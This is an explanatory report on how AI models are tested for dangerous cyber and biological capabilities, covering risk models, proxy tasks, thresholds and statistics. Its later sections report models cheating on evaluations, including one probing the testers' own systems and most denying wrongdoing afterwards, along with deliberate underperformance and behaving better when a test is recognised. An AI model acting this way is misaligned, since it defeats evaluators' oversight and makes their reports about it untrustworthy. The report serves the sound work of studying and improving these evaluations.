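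The formula counts each restart from the beginning as another attempt, but an attacker who fails at the third step may be able to repeat only that step. With three independent tries at a probability of 0.3, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. In the first example, that alone would raise the success rate of the whole attack from 0.03 to about 0.066. A model could more than double the danger by making retries easy, even if each try were no more likely to work. More tries help much less if the attacker fails every time for the same reason, such as a missing skill. SaferAI handled repeated steps by asking experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic in an attack. This saves effort, but the effect of retries is then part of the expert's judgment and isn't estimated separately.

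An attacker may also have more than one route. If one route succeeds with probability 0.03 and another with probability 0.05, and the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.0785. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because it would expose the attacker, the chance of success is that of the chosen route. SaferAI's models allow for both cases. For simplicity, they set the chance of success by any unlisted route to zero, so they tend to underestimate the danger when the list is incomplete.

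The average damage per attack can be most misleading for catastrophes. In the invented example, a successful attack causes $10 million of damage on average. If one success in 10,000 instead caused $100 billion, that would add another $10 million to the average and double the expected harm. Records of a few hundred past attacks would probably contain no such case. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risk when rare events cause much of the harm, and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

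### How far to trust the numbers

SaferAI used expert estimates to turn a model's test scores into the probabilities in its formula. It asked experts to imagine a model that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but no harder ones, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. After discussing one another's answers, they estimated again. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

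In its cyber study, SaferAI found that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attempts, and in others from better odds of success or greater damage.

The evidence behind these results is thin. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they estimated only one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Where the researchers could compare them, the human and AI estimates agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using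 their exact numbers to make decisions.

Some steps also had no good test. SaferAI measured AI capability with two sets of hacking tasks, neither of which tests deception, even though phishing is central to several of the scenarios. The experts had to use a model's performance on code to guess how well it would manipulate an employee.

Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk estimates. Their safety case aims to show that an AI model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk, and they leave others to decide what is acceptable. They argue that attaching a precise probability to test results would suggest a rigour that the field does not yet have. SaferAI's researchers answer that vague predictions are hard to disprove. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, someone can find the faulty assumption, but a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is consistent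 with almost any outcome.

Both positions are reasonable. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for approving or blocking a release, but it can still show that one step matters far more than another, or that two experts disagree only about the number of attackers. In one small check, SaferAI secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. Since the check involved one person and one subject, it shows only that a knowledgeable reader can spot a bad estimate once it is written down.

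### Choosing a proxy task

Testers cannot ask a model to attack a real power station or help a volunteer make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe and easy to score but require similar abilities. NIST gives the example of making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. If the substitute is good, making it requires the same abilities as making the dangerous agent. They can also test a single difficult step on its own, or use a harmless task that experts think draws on similar skills. The less a proxy resembles the real task, the larger the possible error.

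For the scenario in which a non-expert attacks critical infrastructure, Goemans and colleagues chose two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, a participant must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Scoring is quick and unambiguous, since the participant either finds the string or doesn't. But the exercises don't establish whether someone who can solve them could also find a flaw in a working power network.

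The table, which draws on NIST's guidance, lists several ways to present a proxy task to a model, roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Type of test | What testers do | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Score the model's answers to a fixed list, often of hundreds or thousands of questions | Whether the model has relevant knowledge, and how it compares with other models or with people |
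| Expert-graded plans | Ask for instructions or a protocol, and have specialists grade it | Whether the advice is accurate and detailed enough to be useful |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a computer, and check whether it reaches a set goal | Whether the model can complete a digital step by itself |
| Simulated environments | Put the model, or a person whom it advises, in an imitation of a network or laboratory | Whether its abilities hold up when steps connect and things go wrong |
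| Trials with human participants | Compare people who have the model with similar people who do not | How much the model adds to what those people can do |

Testers can run the same question set on every new model at little cost. But a person can know the answer to a question about laboratory work without being able to do the work, and someone who gets the answer from a model may be unable to do it too. Expert grading is closer to real use because the model has to produce a whole plan, but a beginner may still fail to carry out a plan that a specialist finds convincing.

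Trials with human participants are the only tests in the table that measure uplift directly, but they are expensive, and their results apply to a particular model that may soon be out of date. Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers may not face the same practical obstacles as a real attacker, and may be less determined. A trial could therefore underestimate what a committed group would achieve over several months.

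The most realistic type of test also depends on the danger. An agent task can closely resemble real hacking, because a model can try to break into a working computer system with the owner's permission. For biology, a computer can reproduce only part of the work, so testers eventually need people to handle real materials. A model that scores poorly as an agent might still be a good adviser. The reverse is also possible, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model as both an agent and an adviser when the scenario allows it.

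### Why failing an easy test is better evidence than passing it

NIST suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. This works because a model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder real-world task, whereas a model that passes may or may not be able to.

If anyone able to take over a well-defended industrial network, such as a power station's, could also find an obvious flaw in a short piece of code, then a model that cannot find the flaw cannot take over the network. Testers can rule out that danger without building an imitation power station. But if the model finds the flaw, they have learnt very little about whether it could take over the network, since many students could find the flaw too, and they need a harder test. NIST warns that inexpensive tests can suggest dangers that more realistic tests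 do not confirm.

AISI's inability argument uses the same logic. It starts with the least demanding scenarios, so that a model's failure in those is also evidence that it would fail in more demanding ones. NIST applies this logic to safeguard tests too, saying that any stand-in goal should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm.

A model's failure at a proxy task can rule out a danger only if the proxy is easier than the harmful task, and people may misjudge which is easier. They judge difficulty by what humans find hard, but a model may fail at something any technician finds trivial and succeed at something that takes an expert all day. SaferAI ranked one set of hacking tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each, though the researchers note that a task can take a long time because it is tedious, without being technically hard.

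The failure must also be one the attacker cannot make up for. If a model cannot operate a certain program but the attacker can, the model's failure does not prevent the attack, and the model may still help with a step the attacker cannot do alone. Testers who check only whether a model can complete the whole attack by itself could therefore declare it safe when it would be very useful to someone with the skills it lacks.

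Finally, a model's failure at a task is convincing evidence that it lacks the ability only if it performed as well as it can. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. The next section covers how testers check for both. Goemans and colleagues also point out that a company eager to release a product might choose tasks that its model happens to do badly, so they recommend that outsiders review the choice.

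As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and it becomes harder for a developer to argue that they lack dangerous capabilities. The developer then has to show through more realistic tests that the remaining difficulties still stop attackers, or rely on safeguards to keep attackers from using those capabilities.

### Deciding what score matters

To interpret a model's score, testers need to know how people do on the same tasks. In AISI's template, a model gives worrying uplift if it allows a non-expert to perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill level up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts using only the internet solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts with the model also solve 35%, the model has raised them to apprentice level.

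A careful tester would set the alarm threshold lower, perhaps at 25%, because real attackers may have more time than the volunteers, or may train the model further on private collections of software flaws. NIST calls this allowance a margin of safety. The tester would also set the threshold before the test. Otherwise, a developer that sees a result of 30% a week before a launch will be tempted to decide that the limit should have been 35%.

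The thresholds that developers publish usually describe abilities rather than set scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 casualties and $1 billion in California's law.

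OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers a model that, compared with the tools available in 2021, gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fixed date keeps newer AI models out of the comparison, as Meta's revised baseline does. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, similarly covers a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background produce and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

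The companies' higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's CB-2 covers help for attackers, including expert teams with moderate resources, in developing novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. OpenAI's Critical level also covers help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat. But a model can also be Critical if it can carry out the whole process of making a known biological threat without human involvement, which would not be enough to reach CB-2. OpenAI uses High and Critical for cyberattacks too, while Anthropic's CB labels apply only to chemical and biological weapons.

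Both companies use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" that are open to interpretation, so two honest assessors could look at the same trial and disagree about whether it showed meaningful help. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires that failures preventing a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets that limit, partly because they have decades of data on how aircraft parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks.

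The developers write these thresholds themselves. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' safety frameworks, looking for a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm the company would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this. Without such a limit, a company in effect decides what risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether it has become less strict. The review also found that several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors'. If one lowered its standards, the others could follow without any of them appearing to have become more dangerous than the rest.

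## Running a test and judging whether its result can be trusted

A threshold is useful only if testers can trust the score they compare with it. A model can score too low if testers give it poor tools or stop it too early, and too high if it has already seen the answers.

### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on 71 capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the newer one. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, so a report on "Mythos Preview" has to specify which checkpoint the testers had.

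A model may also perform worse if the provider runs it at lower numerical precision or limits how much text it can take in at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers to try a few questions first and compare the scores with those the developer reports.

Next, testers decide which safeguards to apply. AISI normally ran its cyber tests without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It also gave the model open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute now requires a specific reason for internet access, after agents in 10 of 122 runs that July acted against real people and organisations online.

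The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They prompt the model to plan, give it a command line or a programming tool, or have several copies criticise one another's work. They also build a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training computation would have.

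A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the model does well may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks. The International Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb. In a suite of 71 exercises, they would leave only about 14 to 21 for the final score, making it less precise than a score based on all 71.

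Testers also limit how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model can use. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and made five attempts at each exercise, 355 in all. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt under this limit at about $10 in March 2026, so 355 attempts at that price would cost about $3,550.

A program can score these exercises, but written answers need more judgement. Testers often have a second AI model grade them against a detailed rubric, then check a sample of its grades against human judgement.

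After scoring, the testers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. The model may have failed because it misread an instruction, refused the task or ran into a broken program, none of which shows that it lacks the skill. It may also have succeeded by copying an answer.

The last step is to send the developer a report. To reproduce a result, the developer needs to know the model version, prompts, tools, token limit, number of attempts and state of the safeguards. The report should also include an estimate of the result's uncertainty, because luck can affect the result a lot when a task is attempted only five times.

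### Why testers treat a score as a floor

Solving an exercise fairly shows that a model can do it under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have run out of budget. Testers therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The token budget can change the result a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an "80% time horizon" for cyber exercises, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In AISI's earlier work, about 8% of tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

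A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A realistic attack takes longer than a classroom exercise, so a test with a low limit misses the abilities that matter most to a government.

Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If each doubling added four percentage points (an invented figure), then starting from a budget of 10 million tokens, the first four points would take 10 million more tokens, the next four another 20 million, and the four after that another 40 million.

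Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In another invented case, ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, or $50 per success. At $20 each they produce five, or $40 per success, and at $40 each they produce six, or about $67 per success. A tester trying to minimize the cost per success would stop at $20 per attempt. But a hostile state might be willing to pay $67 per success, so the budget should depend on the attacker in the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that scores at high budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while scores at low budgets show what everyone else could.

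A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI estimated that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

A larger budget does not always help, however. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an international exercise on testing agents in which one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failures on a hacking test called Cybench, but raising the limit substantially made almost no difference. AISI suspects the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. METR (2026) concludes that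 a raw score is enough where extra spending barely changes it, but that elsewhere the measure has to take spending into account.

AISI also told the models in its cyber exercises whether they had succeeded, and let them keep trying if they had not. A real hacker usually gets similar feedback, because it is clear whether a break-in worked. But someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to learn of a mistake, so a score obtained with instant feedback could overstate how much the model would help that person.

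### What a few runs can establish

Suppose a model succeeds in all 12 of its attempts at a task. Its true success rate need not be 100%. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*¹². To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, testers can set this chance at 5%:

*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

They can then be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 78%. A model that fails one time in five would still produce a perfect record of this length about 7% of the time.

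The same reasoning applies when a model fails every attempt, so a report that it never succeeded means little without the number of attempts. If it fails ten out of ten attempts, testers solve (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 and can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate, *p*, is below about 26%. A model that succeeded that often would be very useful to an attacker who could try repeatedly. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with the same confidence would take about 300 failures in a row.

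Results in the middle are even less precise. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If one model succeeded three times and its successor six, a government could not safely conclude that the successor was better.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that testers want to know only how well the model does on that particular task. More attempts do not show whether the task is typical. For example, a model might always solve five of ten exercises and never solve the other five. A thousand attempts would put its score at exactly 50%, but on ten new exercises of the same kind it might solve three or seven. A statistical guide from CAISI and its parent agency, announced in NIST's *New Report* in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's own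 items from its accuracy on similar ones. To estimate the latter, testers need more exercises, and creating them takes far more work than rerunning old ones.

AISI said in March 2026 that its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

### How retries change a score

Testers often give a model several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them works. This measure is known as pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates of this kind as the main statistics that the institute reports from pre-deployment tests. The arithmetic is the same as for an attacker who retries a single step. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

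1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (*p* = 0.3) and gets five attempts (*k* = 5), it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵) and a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times (0.3⁵). Testers could therefore accurately report a success rate of 30%, 83% or 0.2% for the same model, depending on which of these they measure.

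Which figure matters more depends on the attack. A criminal who sends an AI agent against thousands of companies can ignore the failures, so the 83% better reflects the danger. The 30% matters more to a spy who has one chance to enter a network before its defenders notice.

Retries can also raise the scores of two models with the same average by very different amounts. If a model has a 30% chance on every exercise, five attempts raise its score to 83%. If it always solves three exercises in ten and never the others, five attempts leave its score at 30%. Publishing results for each exercise would show the difference. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to CAISI after a study of 14 models, makes the related point that accuracy alone does not show how reliable an agent is.

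A developer's best-of-five score is therefore not directly comparable to a government's single-attempt score. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, also objects to comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts and amounts of computation.

### Leaked, broken and outgrown tests

A model may score highly because it memorized the test questions from its training data, which testers call contamination. Contamination can also happen during the test, when an agent with internet access looks up the answer. NIST reports that Scale AI found models' performance fell by about 15% when they couldn't access Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests.

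Testers can keep the questions private so that models do not see them before the test. According to Defense One (2026), NIST has begun a voluntary programme in which developers' models process unseen data, although it initially covers only image analysis. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private test for mistakes.

Mistakes in tests are common enough to matter. In 2026 OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which were only part of the full set, R&D World reported. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests can reject correct solutions, while leaked problems become too easy, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

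Even a sound test can become too easy. Testers call a test saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. AISI warned in May 2026 that models were exceeding its benchmarks for security tasks, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Testers can still use a saturated test to screen weaker models, but it cannot show how far a stronger model has passed the threshold.

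Testers usually respond by writing harder tasks, which need more expert time and larger token budgets. They can also still measure progress on the old tasks by recording how consistently a model solves them and how many tokens it uses. A model that needs a tenth of the tokens its predecessor did has improved, even if both score 100%.

### Cheating

Capable agents sometimes reach a test's goal in ways the testers did not intend. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models tested on cyber exercises attempted to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to.

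*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model. The margins in the table are calculated from the number of runs, with each run treated as independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
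| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods matter more. AISI counted cases using an AI monitor that read each run and may have missed some, so the counts are lower bounds.

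The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case AISI had accidentally set up an impossible exercise, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating. Constantin wrote that most would not admit they had done anything wrong. AISI itself wrote more cautiously that the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

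An attempt to cheat does not necessarily inflate a score. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results came from cheating, because staff review the transcripts by hand. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating that had worked, and *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports it in 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on an internal test of software flaws. These figures are also lower bounds. They are not comparable with AISI's 7.8–14.1%, which counts attempts rather than successes.

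Even a small share of cheated runs can make a test result misleading, because a model may succeed only once or twice on the hardest exercises. If it found the answer for one of those successes on a web page, there is no longer good evidence that it has reached a new level. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI now uses AI models to help its staff read transcripts. Each model rates its confidence, from 1 to 10, that something improper happened, and CAISI averages the ratings. Its published results reported cases that averaged at least 5. NIST explains that the reviewing models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution. But a file of solutions could leak, so CAISI suggests that test designers consider sharing solutions only on request.

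Testers can prevent some cheating by stating the rules clearly, closing loopholes and confirming that each exercise has a solution. Restricting internet access also helps, though it makes the test less like a real attack. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during the test.

An attacker has no reason to follow a test's rules, so testers should not simply discard runs in which a model broke them. In CAISI's test of software flaws, models crashed the target server by overloading it when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw. This is little evidence of skill at exploiting flaws, but crashing a hospital's server would still cause serious harm. Reporting such runs separately keeps them from distorting the score while preserving the evidence they provide.

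### Deliberate underperformance

Besides cheating to raise its score, a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might have trained it to do badly on certain subjects, or the model might have learnt in training that high scores lead to restrictions. Either would undermine an argument that the model is safe because it is unable to do something dangerous, since that argument assumes the model tried to do well on the test.

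In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published an experiment on detecting models that underperform in tests. One team trained a group of models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them. The experiment compared ten detection methods. The second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models, because a model that imitated a weaker one well enough looked like one that really was weaker.

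Further training worked better than prompting. Training the underperforming models on a correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters less to a government trying to measure danger, because an attacker able to do the same training could get the higher performance either way.

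The method requires permission to train the model, which a developer may refuse, and a correct solution to train it on. For the most dangerous tasks, a solution may not exist or may be too sensitive to use. The models in the experiment underperformed because researchers had trained them to, and a model that developed this behavior on its own might respond differently to the method.

### When a model recognises a test

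Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do without being told to. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, in which case evaluators learn little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, the rate of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They secretly broke rules less often when the researchers increased this awareness, and more often when the researchers reduced it. Some of the improvement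 may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 0.4%.

Hiding a test from an AI agent is hard. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment from which staff had tried to remove identifying clues. The agent still named the institute, identified one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how much an agent can learn from a test environment, but not that the agent behaved differently as a result.

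Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. The International Network warns that a model may recognise one without saying so, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

Sceptics conclude that propensity tests are uninformative. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, good results don't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so the results would become less reliable as the stakes rise.

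The sceptics are right to distrust a clean record when the model recognises most of the test runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 20 runs, the chance that it never misbehaves is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If it recognises 90% of runs, its overall rate of misbehaviour falls to 2%, and the chance of a clean record over 20 runs rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The testers would then need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, and no number of runs would be enough if it recognised every one.

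The objection is therefore decisive only if the model recognizes every test. Testers can try to make recognition less likely by removing artificial details from a scenario or building it from records of real work. They can also check whether the model behaves worse in runs where it doesn't seem to suspect a test, or when they alter its internal activity to weaken its recognition. If it does, the original clean record was misleading, but if its behavior stays the same, the record deserves more trust, provided that the change really did reduce the model's awareness of being tested.

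The objection is also weaker when a model behaves badly, because a model that breaks rules while it suspects a test has shown that suspicion does not stop it. Bad behavior is still imperfect evidence, since the model may have treated the scenario as a game in which nobody could get hurt. After the July 2026 incident, AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described its early evidence as mixed.

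Capability tests are less vulnerable than propensity tests to a model recognising that it is being tested. Recognising the test does not help a model that lacks the skill, and it affects a capable model's result only if the model then holds back. When a propensity test finds no bad behaviour, testers can give more weight to what the model could do if it behaved badly, and to whether the developer's monitoring would detect it.

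The remaining way to deal with models recognising tests is to watch them in real use. Before a public release, that use is mostly by the developer itself, so a government tester can learn from it only if the developer shares its records.

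## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

To measure how much a model helps with a biological or chemical weapon, testers must first decide whom it would be helping. They usually consider two cases: a novice might use a model to make a known agent, or a skilled and well-funded group might use one to develop an agent worse than any that exists. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes the first case, and its CB-2 threshold describes the second. OpenAI's High and Critical levels make a similar distinction.

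Testers assess a model's help to novices and to experts separately because the two groups need different things. Novices lack knowledge that any graduate student in the field has, and a model can supply much of it from textbooks and papers. Experts already have that knowledge, so a model helps them significantly only if it offers judgement that few people have.

The two cases also need different tests. For a known agent, testers can check a model's advice against published research, or measure whether beginners get further with a harmless substitute when they have the model. For a weapon that doesn't exist, there are no known answers to check against, so testers have to ask specialists to judge the model's ideas, or set it a harmless design problem with a measurable answer. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large trial with novices expects trials with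 experts to be substantially harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. The public evidence about novices is therefore much better than the evidence about experts.

### Why testers look beyond knowledge

Testers treat hands-on skill and obtaining materials as the bottlenecks because a model's text does not remove them. Keeping living cells free of contamination, for example, takes practice and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Chemical weapons also require larger quantities because a chemical, unlike a contagious pathogen, doesn't multiply after its release. This difference helps explain why most published tests concern biology.

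Skill is the easiest of these bottlenecks to study, because volunteers can attempt harmless procedures in a real laboratory. Acquisition is much harder to study. In one test, built by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, a model must design DNA that would pass the screening that companies apply to orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model met all of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. But the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether a design would work, and it plans to stop using the test.

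### Question sets on laboratory work

The best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, most of which include an image. The questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

Experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, or 2.6 times the experts' average.

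The VCT is now of little use for ranking the leading models. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, so the two swapped places. With 279 questions, a score near 58% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is larger than any of these differences. Developers also use different parts of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%, and warns against reading its results as scores on the whole test.

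The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the institute's two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed this human baseline in biology in 2024, and the best later exceeded it by about 60% in relative terms, which puts their score at roughly 61%.

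The gap was wider on questions about troubleshooting. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83%. AISI also tested models on photographs that a struggling beginner might send, such as one of a dish that may be contaminated. Until mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. Some models then began to do better than the experts.

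These results rule out the argument that today's leading models have too little knowledge to be dangerous, but they do not show that a novice could use that knowledge. A virologist who writes a test question has already identified the relevant details and described them in the right terms, while a beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

### Writing a protocol and designing DNA

AISI tests whether models can write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. It asks them for protocols for procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. To check the scores, AISI had people carry out a selection of the protocols in a laboratory.

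AISI also compared two groups of non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. One group used a model, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the odds ratio of 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, which is a 34% chance of success, 3.4 times the internet group's. If 40% had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a 76% chance, only 1.9 times the internet group's.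 AISI's report does not give the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell how large the practical difference was. It was probably substantial, but it applies only to writing instructions.

Models did less well at designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. AISI gave models web search and standard biology software, and they learnt to find the necessary sequences in online databases, even when the instructions did not name those sequences. They still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

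In its report, AISI says that novices in internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is the report's most striking claim but also its least detailed. The report gives no success rates and no results for novices without a model. Heavier use may not have caused the success, because a determined volunteer might both ask more questions and work more carefully. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this research.

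AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and its figures are still the main biology results that governments have published. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside AISI's results on biology questions and plasmid design.

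### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to work with internet access alone and 77 to work with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

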